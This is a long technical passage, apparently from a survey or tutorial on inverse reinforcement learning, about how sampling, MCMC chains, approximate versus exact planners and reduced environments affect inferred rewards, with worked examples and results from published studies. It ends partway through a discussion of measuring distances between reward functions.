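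Each step of gradient ascent changes a route's reward in proportion to the share of days on which she took it, minus the share that the current reward predicts. If the mountain pass is missing from the sample, both shares are zero, so its reward stays at 0. The river road ends up at 0.20 and the high street at −0.20, which reproduces her 60–40 split. The pass therefore ranks above the high street, which she used 40 times. If the river road closes, an agent that optimises this reward will take the pass.

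A single sample of the pass would fix this, because every gradient step would then push its reward down. The chance that $n$ samples all miss it is $0.99^n$, which is 0.90 for 10 samples, 0.61 for 50 and 0.007 for 500. If an experimenter runs the inference with 10 samples and again with 20 independent ones, both runs miss the pass with probability $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, so she will usually see no change and may conclude that 10 samples were enough. If the larger run reuses the first 10 samples, the probability is 82%. She would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of drawing the pass at least once.

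Repeating the small run with different random seeds is an unreliable fix, since there is a 61% chance that five runs of 10 samples all miss the pass. This assumes that each run draws its samples once and keeps them. An algorithm that draws 10 new trajectories at each of 100 gradient steps will almost certainly sample the pass at some point, although about nine in ten steps will miss it. Papers should therefore report both the total number of draws and the number per step.

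The bias formula is also unreliable with this few samples. Suppose a candidate reward gives trajectories an importance weight of 100 in a region that the sampler hits with probability 0.01, and a weight of 1 everywhere else. That region then accounts for just over half of $Z$, and the errors in $\log Z$ are as follows.

| Samples | Chance of missing the region | Bias from the formula | Actual bias |
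|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | −1.23 | −0.46 |
| 50 | 0.61 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| 500 | 0.007 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

In practice, an experimenter has to estimate $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ from the same samples. A run that misses the region has ten weights of exactly 1, so its estimated variance and bias are both zero. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic equal to $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is then 10, its maximum. If one of the ten samples lands in the region, the effective sample size drops to 1.2. A low value is a good reason to distrust the estimate, but the value can also be high simply because no sample has landed in the region yet.

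### Guided cost learning and better samplers

Drawing more trajectories from a poor sampler is a slow way to improve the estimate. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, improved the sampler instead. Earlier methods for robots with unknown dynamics had drawn trajectories uniformly or close to the demonstrations. The ideal proposal is the distribution that the reward itself predicts, because every importance weight then equals $Z$ and the variance is zero. But this distribution depends on the reward that the algorithm is still trying to infer, so guided cost learning improves the two together:

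1. Run the current controller and add its trajectories to a pool.
2. Update the cost function (a neural network) using the demonstrations and the pool.
3. Improve the controller a little under the new cost, with a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, and go back to step 1.

The sampler therefore keeps moving towards regions where the current cost is low. If the cost is wrongly low somewhere the controller can reach, the controller tends to go there, and the next update can use its trajectories to raise the cost there.

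The bonus for randomness is necessary because the behaviour model requires a distribution of trajectories. On a simple task with a known answer, Finn and colleagues found that without the bonus, the algorithm recovered the right average path but no spread around it. Leaving out the importance weights produced far too much spread. So a controller can become a worse sampler as it gets better at finding the single best trajectory, and an ablation that counted only optimisation steps would record this as a gain in planner strength.

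Small batches of samples caused a more dramatic failure. Finn and colleagues found that the objective could, and often did, become unbounded unless they added the demonstrations to the sampled trajectories. If a demonstrated trajectory is missing from the sample, raising its reward $r(\tau)$ leaves $\hat Z$ almost unchanged, so the fit improves without limit. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes the remedy as drawing half the samples from the demonstrations and half from the controller. This fixes the problem for demonstrated trajectories but doesn't help with a mountain pass that neither the driver nor the controller has taken.

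Finn and colleagues also report something close to a sample-count ablation. On simulated navigation, reaching and peg-insertion tasks, giving the earlier methods more samples generally did not improve their performance, which they attribute to all the samples coming from the same distribution. They measured task performance, so the inferred costs may still have changed. A different sampler did much better, but someone who had varied only the number of samples could easily have concluded that sampling was not the problem.

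The difference was large on a real robot. With 100 samples, an earlier method with a fixed sampler never placed a dish in a rack, while guided cost learning succeeded every time with 90. In a harder task, guided cost learning poured 84.7% of the almonds into a cup and the earlier method poured 10%. However, the 84.7% came from a controller that the algorithm trained alongside the cost for that position of the cup. When Finn and colleagues trained a new controller from scratch on a finished cost, it reached only 34%. They describe the learned cost as local because of the choice of sampling distribution. A sampler that follows the current cost still leaves most of the environment unvisited, and a planner used for evaluation can enter those unvisited parts.

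*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, still calls estimating $Z$ the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy approach. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) point out in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* that a trajectory missing from a small sample can be more probable than the demonstration. They consider this typical of IRL methods of this kind.

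Mehrdad and colleagues' algorithm searches for such trajectories with an optimal-control solver, which finds the best trajectory it can under the current cost at each iteration. The algorithm adds this trajectory to the set, and the next update makes it less attractive relative to the demonstration. Finding a good trajectory therefore doesn't depend on random sampling, although the solver can get stuck and miss one. In tests with a simulated point moving around obstacles, the algorithm kept only the latest trajectory and converged in two to six iterations. The researchers judged the inferred costs by the trajectories those costs produced, so the tests don't show how close the cost weights came to the true ones.

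The same idea gives an easy check on any sampling method. One can plan under the inferred reward with a separate planner, list several of the best trajectories, and see whether the sample contains similar ones. In the driver example, the two best routes would be the river road and the mountain pass, and the pass would be missing from the sample.

### Exact and sampled likelihoods on small grids

When the exact likelihood is feasible to compute, the effect of sampling can be measured directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* (Kangasrääsiö and Kaski, 2017) does this for an agent that walks from the edge of a grid to a goal at its centre. The agent pays an unknown penalty for each of two or three kinds of terrain, and the observer knows only where each walk began and how many steps it took. The exact likelihood sums the probabilities of every path that fits this observation.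 The Monte Carlo version simulates walks under the candidate reward and counts how many match.

On 9-by-9 and 11-by-11 grids, the errors in the penalties inferred by the exact and Monte Carlo methods did not differ significantly over 30 runs. The exact method's run time grew rapidly with grid size, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. Even on these small grids, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had to leave out walks of more than 12 steps to keep the exact method feasible, which removed 3% of the observations on the smaller grid and 7% on the larger. The Monte Carlo method, which used 1,000 simulated walks in the timing test, scaled much better.

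This is good evidence that a modest number of samples can be enough, but the conditions were favourable. The simulated walks came from the policy that the candidate reward predicted, so they needed no correction for a mismatched proposal distribution. The observations, a starting cell and a step count, also have few possible values, so simulated walks often match them. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski note that if the observer had seen complete paths, a simulated walk might almost never match one exactly.

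They also measured how far each inferred reward was from the truth, but a planner-strength ablation needs the distance between the two inferred rewards, because two estimates can be equally wrong in different directions. Both versions used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to find the agent's policy before computing any likelihood. If Q-learning stopped short of the optimal policy, the error affected both versions, and comparing them could not detect it.

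Jensen's inequality works in the opposite direction here. The simulated walks estimate the probability of the observation itself, so the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average, and it is minus infinity if no walk matches the observation. To avoid infinite values, Kangasrääsiö and Kaski added $1/N$ to each estimated probability, where $N$ is the number of simulated walks. An unmatched observation then contributes −6.9 to the log-likelihood with 1,000 walks and −9.2 with 10,000. An ablation over $N$ would therefore change the penalty for surprising observations along with the sampling error.

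In an earlier version of the paper, a method that compared only the lengths of simulated and observed walks recovered the penalties more accurately than the exact likelihood did on 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 grids. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest that the exact likelihood was relatively flat near its peak, and that this made the peak harder for the outer optimiser to find.

### Sampling rewards from the posterior

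Bayesian IRL typically samples rewards by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). A basic version starts from some reward and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a small random change to the current reward.
2. Plan under the proposed reward and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
3. Multiply this likelihood by the prior probability of the proposed reward, and divide by the same product for the current reward.
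4. Move to the proposed reward with a probability equal to this ratio, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds 1. Record wherever the chain now is.

In the long run, the chain visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that MCMC can sample from the true posterior but scales poorly to higher dimensions. The chain samples from the true posterior only if step 2 computes the true likelihood. With a one-step planner in the five-state corridor, a longer chain would more precisely estimate a posterior that puts reward all along the path. Lengthening the chain can therefore show whether it has run long enough, but testing the planner requires changing step 2.

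A chain that stops too early can produce a wrong reward, so an experimenter has to rule this out before comparing planners. Neighbouring rewards in a chain resemble each other, so 1,000 steps carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.95 and fades geometrically with distance, 1,000 steps carry about as much information as 26 independent draws. A chain mixes well if it moves quickly around the whole posterior. Experimenters also normally discard the first part of a chain, the warm-up, because it still depends on the starting point.

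A chain that mixes poorly can look stable. Suppose the river road is scenic and has no traffic lights. Either a taste for scenery or a dislike of traffic lights would explain the driver's trips, and a prior that favours simple rewards can give the posterior a separate peak for each. If a chain has a 1-in-1,000 chance per step of crossing between peaks, it stays at its first peak for 500 steps with probability 0.61, and for 1,000 steps with probability 0.37. To detect this, one can start several chains from very different rewards and compare the differences between their averages with the variation within each chain. Agreement between the chains is reassuring only if the starting points were far enough apart to reach different peaks.

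Chain lengths vary a lot in practice. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 100 warm-up steps and then 200, 500 or 1,000 more, depending on the environment, and kept every other sample. Its sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses gradients to make long moves, so each step can achieve more than a small random change. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski drew 10,000 samples with a 1,000-step warm-up, all from one starting point. This was feasible because their chain ran on a statistical approximation of the likelihood surface, fitted to a few hundred planned rewards. When they used only the approximation's average and ignored its uncertainty, the likelihood was often unrealistically narrow.

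Without such a shortcut, sampling rewards and simulating trajectories draw on the same computing time. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) explains that MCMC is computationally demanding in IRL because evaluating the likelihood of each sampled reward requires its own inner planning. A chain of 10,000 rewards with 1,000 simulated trajectories each takes ten million simulations. If computing time is fixed, a stronger planner therefore means a shorter chain.

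Too few trajectories can also make the chain get stuck. The log-likelihood subtracts $\log Z$ once for each demonstration, so with 100 demonstrations from the same starting point, an error of 0.1 in $\log Z$ changes the likelihood by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the current reward's $\hat Z$ is too low by that much by chance, and the algorithm stores the estimate, the chain will reject almost every move away from that reward. The most direct remedy is to simulate more trajectories per reward, even though the symptom looks like a mixing problem.

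Some methods, such as Chen and colleagues', avoid the inner planning by working with Q-values. ValueWalk, a sampler in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mainly samples Q-functions and then converts them into rewards just by rearranging the Bellman equation.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also models uncertainty over Q-values directly, but it fits an approximate posterior instead of running a chain. This avoids the risk of stopping a chain too early, but the approximation may be too simple to match the posterior's shape, and extra samples cannot fix that. The PAC experiments included a different variational method, whose uncertainty estimates were unreliable for choosing which demonstrations to request next.

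## Exact planning on reduced environments

If every planner in an ablation is weak, they can all return the same wrong reward. In the driver example, runs with 10 and 20 samples usually agreed because both missed the mountain pass. Comparing a weak planner with an exact one avoids this problem, but exact planning is rarely feasible on the full-size task. The experimenter can instead shrink the task until exact planning is feasible and compare the planners on the smaller version.

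On a small task with known transition probabilities, exact planning means running value iteration for long enough. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, Q-values that start at zero are off by at most $10\times0.9^m$ after $m$ sweeps over all the states, which is less than 0.0003 after 100 sweeps. A 14-by-14 grid has at most 196 states, so even a slow computer can do this at every step of the inference loop.

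### What a smaller task leaves out

The simplest reduction is a smaller map. Suppose the experimenter crops the driver's map to show only the river road and the high street, leaving out the mountain pass. Exact inference on this map gives the river road a reward of 0.20 and the high street −0.20, the same values the 10-sample planner returned when it missed the pass. The weak and exact planners agree, but only because neither evaluates the pass. On the full map, exact inference would give the pass a much lower reward than the other two, since the driver could have taken it on any of 100 mornings and never did. The reduced task must therefore include the options the demonstrator turned down as well as the ones she took.

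Cropping also cuts off trips that continue beyond the edge. A driver on her way to a supermarket outside the map seems to be heading for the edge, so the algorithm puts a reward there. One can give each exit its own adjustable reward to stand for everything beyond it, but the demonstrations may not determine these extra parameters.

Preferences may also differ from place to place. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues divide the world's roads into regions and fit a separate reward in each. A reward fitted in one region did worse in other regions, and they attribute this to local preferences. So a reward inferred in one town can differ from one inferred for the whole country even if planning is perfect in both.

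Shortening the episode is risky because an exact planner for a short task is a shallow planner for the long one. If an experimenter treats each move in the five-state corridor as the start of a two-move episode, the "exact" planner is the same as the depth-2 planner, and inference with it assigns a reward of 0.81 to state 3. Two-move episodes are safe if the demonstrator's task actually ended after two moves and the demonstrator knew it. Fixing both ends of each segment is also safe for inferring penalties, such as a penalty on effort.

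Another reduction keeps only the states near the demonstrations. This reduction is the most likely to delete rejected options, because they are often far from where the demonstrator went. A wrongly high reward in a deleted area then does not lower the likelihood. Barnes and colleagues suggest a milder version as future work, which would keep every road on a "reasonable" path, defined as one within some margin of the current best path. They expect it to be difficult in practice because each origin-destination pair needs its own pruned map. It would also complicate an ablation because the best path depends on the current reward. The task would therefore change during inference, and it could change differently for the weak and exact planners.

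### Merging road segments in Google Maps

States can also be merged, and here Barnes and colleagues measured the effect. In their graph, nodes are stretches of road and links are turns. If a node has only one exit, they merge it into the next node and add up the features of both. They also split nodes with many exits into several nodes with fewer exits, because the program reserves the same number of exit slots for every node and a few busy junctions would otherwise waste a lot of memory.

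| Graph | Nodes | Slots per node | Training steps per second | Route accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 124,402 | 4.9 | 0.373 | 45.4% |
| Split | 125,278 | 3.0 | 0.412 | 45.5% |
| Merged | 84,069 | 4.9 | 0.843 | 45.5% |
| Split and merged | 84,944 | 3.0 | 0.993 | 45.5% |

Together, the two steps removed 32% of the nodes and made training 2.7 times faster, while barely changing route accuracy. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) rose from 9.371 to 9.389.

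Merging is harmless when the reward is linear, because a driver on a road with no turnings has no choice to make and the summed features give the summed reward. With a nonlinear reward, such as a neural network, the merged node can have a different reward from the two originals combined. For example, if the reward for a stretch of road is minus the square root of its length in metres, two 100-metre stretches have a total reward of −20, but one merged 200-metre stretch has a reward of about −14.

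Splitting a junction leaves the exit probabilities unchanged under the maximum causal entropy model but can change them under the Boltzmann model. In both models, each exit of a junction with four equally good exits has a probability of 25%. The junction can be split into a node with two of the exits and a link to a second node with the other two. The maximum causal entropy model uses a smoothed maximum, which gives the link the combined weight of the two exits behind it, so all four exits keep their 25%. The Boltzmann model uses the ordinary maximum, which gives the link the weight of only one exit, so each exit on the first node gets 33% and each exit behind the link gets 17%.

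Compression also changes how far ahead a depth-limited planner searches. After merging, ten steps generally cover more road, so a ten-step planner is stronger on the merged graph than on the original. An ablation should measure depth in the same unit, such as kilometres, on both graphs. Barnes and colleagues compared routes and likelihoods, but neither comparison shows whether the inferred rewards stayed the same.

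### From the small task to the full one

With a suitable reduced task, the experiment goes as follows.

1. Record or simulate demonstrations in the reduced task itself, so that the demonstrator and the planner have the same options.
2. Infer the reward with the weak planner and again with the exact planner, keep everything else the same, and measure the distance between the two rewards.
3. Enlarge the task and repeat step 2 for as long as exact planning remains affordable.
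4. Keep enlarging the task with the weak planner alone, and track the reward on features that all the sizes share.

The distance in step 2 is the approximation error on the reduced task. If the demonstrator is a program, the experimenter also knows the true reward and can check whether the exact planner recovers it. If it does, the behaviour model, the allowed rewards and the environment model are good enough for that task, and any further error with the weak planner comes from weak planning. With human demonstrators, the experimenter needs other evidence about what they want, which she could get, for example, by paying them to reach stated goals.

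Success with the exact planner on a small task doesn't limit how badly the weak planner does at full size. A depth-5 planner is exact on the five-state corridor, so its approximation error there is zero. If we add one state and make state 6 the goal, the depth-5 planner predicts under the true reward that the demonstrator will move right from state 1 99.9% of the time, but with $\beta=10$ she does so only 66% of the time. The goal is five moves away, so the planner's search reaches it only if she moves right immediately. In a ten-state corridor, the search doesn't reach the goal from states 1 to 4, so the planner predicts 50%, while she moves right 61% to 75% of the time.

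The approximation error can therefore stay at zero across a series of environment sizes and then jump. A flat series is reassuring only if there is a reason to expect the same at full size, such as a planner depth that covers the longest trip. Sampling planners have a similar problem with long episodes, because small mismatches between the sampler and the predicted behaviour multiply with every step.

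The behaviour model may also fail as the task grows. A person may plan a route across a village almost perfectly but rely on habit or signposts to cross a country. Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments, but they call this a strong assumption because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

In step 4, the reward inferred with the weak planner may change because the planner plans less well on the larger task or because that task includes new evidence, such as the mountain pass. Running the weak planner at two strengths on each size helps distinguish these causes. If doubling its depth doesn't change the reward at either size, but the reward differs between sizes, new evidence is the more likely cause. Barnes and colleagues found that route accuracy was nearly constant across regions with very different numbers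 of states. This is only weak evidence that their planner works equally well at different sizes, because each region also has its own roads, drivers and reward.

### The maze experiments of Shah and colleagues

Shah and colleagues used only tasks small enough for exact planning. Each 14-by-14 maze had seven squares with a reward or penalty, and walls filled at most half of the grid. They averaged the results over 10 runs with different random seeds. Each run used 8,000 demonstrations, each showing the demonstrator's complete policy for a maze, so a shortage of observed behaviour can't explain the errors.

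Shah and colleagues' approximate planner is a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps of value iteration. The network computes Q-values for each square from the squares around it, takes the maximum over actions as the square's value, and repeats this 10 times. It learns its weights from examples of behaviour and is not given the transition probabilities. To infer a reward, the algorithm freezes the weights and adjusts the reward by gradient descent until the network's predicted policy matches the demonstrated one. For exact planning, they replaced the network with soft value iteration, which uses a smoothed maximum because gradient descent needs a differentiable function.

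Their own comparison concerns algorithms that learn how the demonstrator plans. Algorithm 1 trains the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards and then infers the rewards of the other 1,000. Algorithm 2 knows none of the rewards. It starts with a network trained to copy an optimal agent and then adjusts the network and the rewards together. For an optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards earned 86.9% of the maximum with Algorithm 1 and 86.2% with Algorithm 2, compared with 98.1% with exact planning. (The appendix lists 86.2% for a variant that alternates between adjusting the network and the rewards, and 88.5% for the joint version.)

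This comparison changes more than the planner. The exact method correctly assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, whereas Algorithm 1 has to learn how the demonstrator behaves. The appendix also has results for a network trained only to copy an optimal agent, which makes the same assumption as the exact planner. Comparing that network with the exact planner is much closer to a planner-strength ablation, although Shah and colleagues don't interpret the results that way. The last column of the table below changes the assumption instead, using a network trained to copy a Boltzmann agent.

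| Demonstrator | Network, assumes optimal | Exact, assumes optimal | Network, assumes Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 98.1% | 73.9% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 96.1% | 74.4% |
| Sophisticated | 87.5% | 96.7% | 77.1% |
| Myopic | 82.8% | 87.5% | 77.0% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 97.5% | 70.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 98.9% | 74.7% |
| Boltzmann | 8.5% | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| Noisy naive | 52.8% | 47.7% | 77.3% |
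| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5% | 48.0% | 74.5% |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7% | 83.4% | 90.8% |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0% | 8.7% | 84.1% |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7% | 92.1% | 91.3% |

The naive demonstrator overvalues immediate rewards and doesn't foresee that nearby rewards will tempt it. The sophisticated demonstrator also overvalues immediate rewards, but it foresees the temptation and plans to avoid it. The myopic demonstrator looks only a few steps ahead. The overconfident and underconfident demonstrators misjudge how often their moves will go as intended. The noisy versions choose actions by the Boltzmann rule.

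Exact planning improved the results for all six noise-free demonstrators, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Five are not optimal, so assuming optimality was wrong, yet the rewards inferred from four of these still earned at least 96% of the maximum. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because an algorithm that assumes optimality can identify the best square as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches it, and knowing that square is enough to do well in these mazes. The score was lower, at 87.5%, for the myopic demonstrator, which may never head for the best square.

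With noise, the assumption often mattered far more than the planner, most of all for the Boltzmann demonstrator. For the noisy naive demonstrator, exact planning lowered the score from 52.8% to 47.7%. This may partly be chance, since the first figure has a margin of ±2.3, but exact planning could also do worse when the assumption is wrong. The exact planner then fits the wrong model more faithfully, while the network's errors may happen to reduce the effect of the wrong assumption.

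The table has no column for exact planning with the Boltzmann assumption. That column would show how much of the remaining error for the Boltzmann demonstrator (90.7%) comes from the network, and it is the first thing to add in a repeat of the experiment.

The two columns that assume optimality also differ in more than accuracy. The network has a fixed architecture, learned weights and training errors, and soft value iteration has none of these. Soft value iteration also uses a smoothed maximum, so its values are not quite those of an optimal agent. A cleaner ablation would run soft value iteration for 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 sweeps, so that only the number of sweeps changes.

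Shah and colleagues conclude in their abstract that learning the demonstrator's planner has some benefit, but that the loss from giving up exact planning is much larger. Their appendix supports this for noise-free demonstrators, where exact planning beat Algorithm 1 on all six. Algorithm 1 did better on five of the six noisy demonstrators, often by a wide margin, and reached 98.5% for the noisy naive demonstrator and 91.4% for the Boltzmann one. Across all twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 averaged 89.5% and exact planning 71.9%. So whether giving up exact planning is worthwhile depends mostly on how wrong the assumed behaviour model is.

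### Better rewards with worse predictions

For the optimal demonstrator, exact planning inferred a better reward than the network that assumes optimality, but after Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it predicted only 26% of the demonstrator's actions, compared with 61% for the network. The pattern is the same for the other noise-free demonstrators, with 20% to 26% for exact planning and 54% to 62% for the network. Random guessing would get 20%, because there are five possible actions (four directions and staying put).

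Several actions are often equally good in these mazes, and Shah and colleagues mention that this makes high accuracy difficult. But such ties affect both planners, and the paper doesn't explain the gap between them. It is also unclear why one planner predicts barely better than chance when its inferred reward reaches 98% of the maximum. One could check how each method breaks ties, and whether the scale of the inferred reward makes the predicted choices nearly random.

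The method that predicted actions most accurately inferred some of the worst rewards. When Shah and colleagues trained the network and the rewards together, without first teaching the network to copy an optimal agent, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, but the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. This score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards contained no information about them and that the network had learned the behaviour by itself. Shah and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that this is always possible, because for any reward some planner produces the observed behaviour. An ablation of planner strength scored by predictive accuracy would have ranked this method first and exact planning last.

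### Exact and approximate solutions in economics

Economists have compared exact and approximate planning inside an inference loop since the 1990s. They estimate the preferences and earnings that would explain people's choices between jobs and schooling over many years, which involves solving a planning problem for every candidate set of parameters. Wolpin and Keane (1994), in *The Solution and Estimation of Discrete Choice Dynamic Programming Models*, proposed solving only some of the states by simulation and filling in the values of the rest by regression. They judged the method by how closely it mimicked the exact solution and by its parameter estimates, and found its performance excellent on both counts. Eisenhauer (2019), in *The approximate solution of finite‐horizon discrete‐choice dynamic programming models*, successfully recomputed their quality checks and stressed the trade-off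 between computing time and accuracy.

*Revisiting the solution of dynamic discrete choice models* (Britton and Waltmann, 2021) tested the method again on the same model. In each of 40 periods, a person chooses between blue-collar work, white-collar work, school and staying at home. The state includes her schooling, her experience in each kind of work and whether she was in school the previous period. Random shocks affect wages and tastes, so the planner has to average over them in every state. The full solution requires 163,409 such averages, and estimation may require solving the model thousands of times.

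Britton and Waltmann first gave the planner the true parameters and compared simulated careers with those from a very accurate solution. With at most 500 states simulated per period, the original method usually got between 90% and 98% of the choices right. Their improved version always got more than 97%. It spreads the random draws more evenly, drops the regression when it becomes unreliable, and gives priority to simulating the states that people in the data reach. This last change is a safer way to focus on states near the demonstrations than removing the other states, because the planner keeps them and gives them rougher values.

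They then estimated the parameters from simulated data on 2,000 people and used the estimates to predict the effect of a $500 tuition subsidy. They always used the full solution for the predictions, so the inference planner varied while the evaluation planner stayed the same, as a planner-strength ablation requires. The table gives the predicted change in average years, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

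| Inference planner | Years of school | Years of white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| True parameters | 1.46 (0.03) | 2.08 (0.11) |
| Full solution | 1.54 (0.04) | 2.28 (0.18) |
| Original method, 500 states | 1.40 (0.04) | 2.38 (0.40) |
| Original method, 250 states | 1.06 (0.46) | 1.39 (1.29) |
| Improved method, 250 states | 1.53 (0.05) | 2.26 (0.19) |

The weakest planner shifted the average prediction and made predictions vary much more between runs. With 250 states, the standard deviation for schooling was about eleven times that of the full solution, so the difference measured from a single run of each planner could have varied widely. The errors in the parameters were also much larger with the original method at 250 states, but with the improved method they were very close to those of the full solution.

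The data came from the model itself, so the behaviour model was correct by construction, and the comparison isolates the planner well. But Britton and Waltmann dropped the 6 of 30 runs with the lowest likelihood for each method, to guard against outliers and numerical problems. If a weak planner sometimes fails completely, this could hide some of the failures. The full solution is also not quite exact, because it too averages over random draws. When they gave both methods equal computing time, the improved approximation beat the full solution, which used fewer draws, except at computing times longer than about a minute. A planner that visits every state is not necessarily stronger if it estimates each state's value badly.

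Britton and Waltmann also enlarged the model by adding two types of people, one slightly better paid in blue-collar work and the other in white-collar work, which doubled the number of states. In most runs, the original method did even better than before and got about 99% of the choices right. In a minority of runs it performed very badly, because the regression became unstable when one option was almost always the best. Success on a small task may therefore not carry over to a larger one, and a few test runs on the larger model could easily have included none of these failures.

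### Planning with the demonstrator's own policy

Some methods avoid most of the planning by using the demonstrations to estimate what the demonstrator will do later. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that four methods from machine learning and economics fit the same likelihood and differ in how they compute the soft value function, the Q-function of the maximum causal entropy model. For a fixed policy $\tilde\pi$, with discounting, this function satisfies

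$$Q^{\tilde\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,E_{s'\sim T,\;a'\sim\tilde\pi}\big[Q^{\tilde\pi}(s',a')-\log\tilde\pi(a'\mid s')\big].$$

The predicted probability of each action is then proportional to $\exp Q^{\tilde\pi}(s,a)$. The methods differ only in the policy they use for $\tilde\pi$.

- Maximum causal entropy IRL and the nested fixed point algorithm use the policy that is optimal for the current reward. They have to solve for it again at every gradient step, which is exact planning.
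- The conditional choice probability method uses the demonstrator's observed choice frequencies. These don't depend on the reward, so the algorithm can do most of the work once, in advance.
- The nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm starts in the same way, fits a reward, replaces $\tilde\pi$ with the policy it has just fitted, and repeats.

In the nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm, the number of rounds can set planner strength. One round is the conditional choice probability method, and further rounds converge to the exact answer, usually in fewer than ten, if the initial estimate of the policy is close enough. An ablation could therefore go from a low-compute approximation to exact planning by changing only the number of rounds.

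Sanghvi and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks small enough for exact planning. They also measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards. In a grid with obstacles, where three features describe every square, exact planning did well with a few demonstrated trajectories. The approximate methods did poorly at first and caught up as trajectories were added. In mountain car, with a separate feature for every state, all the methods did poorly with little data and equally well from about 400 trajectories. On a grid of coloured objects with a neural-network reward, the amount of data again mattered and the planner made no visible difference.

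In these methods, the accuracy of the approximate planner also depends on the demonstrations. With few trajectories, the observed frequencies are a poor guide to what the demonstrator would do next, so more data reduces the approximation error as well as the sampling error. If the approximate and exact planners lead to different rewards, an experimenter can repeat the comparison with more demonstrations. The gap should close if the demonstrator fits the behaviour model. If the gap remains, the behaviour model may be wrong, because the observed frequencies describe what she does later, while the exact planner assumes that she will act as the model prescribes.

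The time saved grows with the size of the task. On a 16-by-16 grid with four colours, exact planning took 32 seconds and the conditional choice probability method took 2.4. On a 64-by-64 grid, they took 10,699 and 104 seconds. Mountain car has continuous position and velocity, so it also had to be reduced before exact planning was possible. Sanghvi and colleagues divided position and velocity into 10,000 discrete states and estimated the transition probabilities from the demonstrated trajectories. Both methods used the same estimated transitions, so comparing their results can't detect errors in those estimates.

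### Inferring rewards without a planner

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, remove the planner. They train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. They reran the maze experiments of Shah and colleagues with 30 trials instead of 10. Each trial used 5,000 mazes with known rewards for training, another 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The rewards the network predicted earned close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators, and it matched or beat Algorithm 1 on every one. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from not having to learn a planner and then work backwards through it.

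This method has no planner strength to vary, but it is useful alongside an ablation on a reduced task. If it recovers a good reward and exact planning doesn't, the behaviour contained enough information, so ambiguity or scarce data can't fully explain the failure. For the Boltzmann demonstrator in the mazes, this points to the assumption of optimality as the main problem. The comparison slightly favours this method, though, because the training examples also teach the network what rewards in these mazes usually look like.

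The method also worked on simulated robot tasks too large for the exact planner used in the mazes. In one, the robot had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, and the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal at once, a policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. When the labelled examples didn't cover the places a policy might explore, the inferred reward was sometimes high where the true reward was not, and policies trained on it exploited these errors.

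Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data their method does as well as the behaviour allows, provided the behaviour in training and in use comes from the same distribution. Known rewards are easiest to get on small, artificial tasks, but the proof doesn't cover a network trained on those tasks and then applied to behaviour at full size. Such a network therefore can't replace a strong planner on the full task.

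## Measuring whether the inferred reward has changed

An ablation produces one inferred reward for each planner strength, and the experimenter has to decide whether these rewards differ. Subtracting one from another is a poor test, because two rewards can differ in almost every value and still lead to the same behaviour.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Suppose a driver can reach her office over a bridge or through a tunnel. Both routes take two moves, and $\gamma=0.9$. The table gives three possible reward functions and the discounted total for each route.

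| Move | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to bridge | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Bridge to office | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Start to tunnel | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Tunnel to office | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total by bridge** | 9 | 18 | 6.3 |
| **Total by tunnel** | 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 |

Rewards A and B both favour the bridge, and C favours the tunnel. Yet the straight-line distance between their lists of numbers is 23.9 for A and B and only 3 for A and C. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *STARC* that this distance can be large for rewards that rank all policies the same way and small for rewards that rank them in opposite orders.

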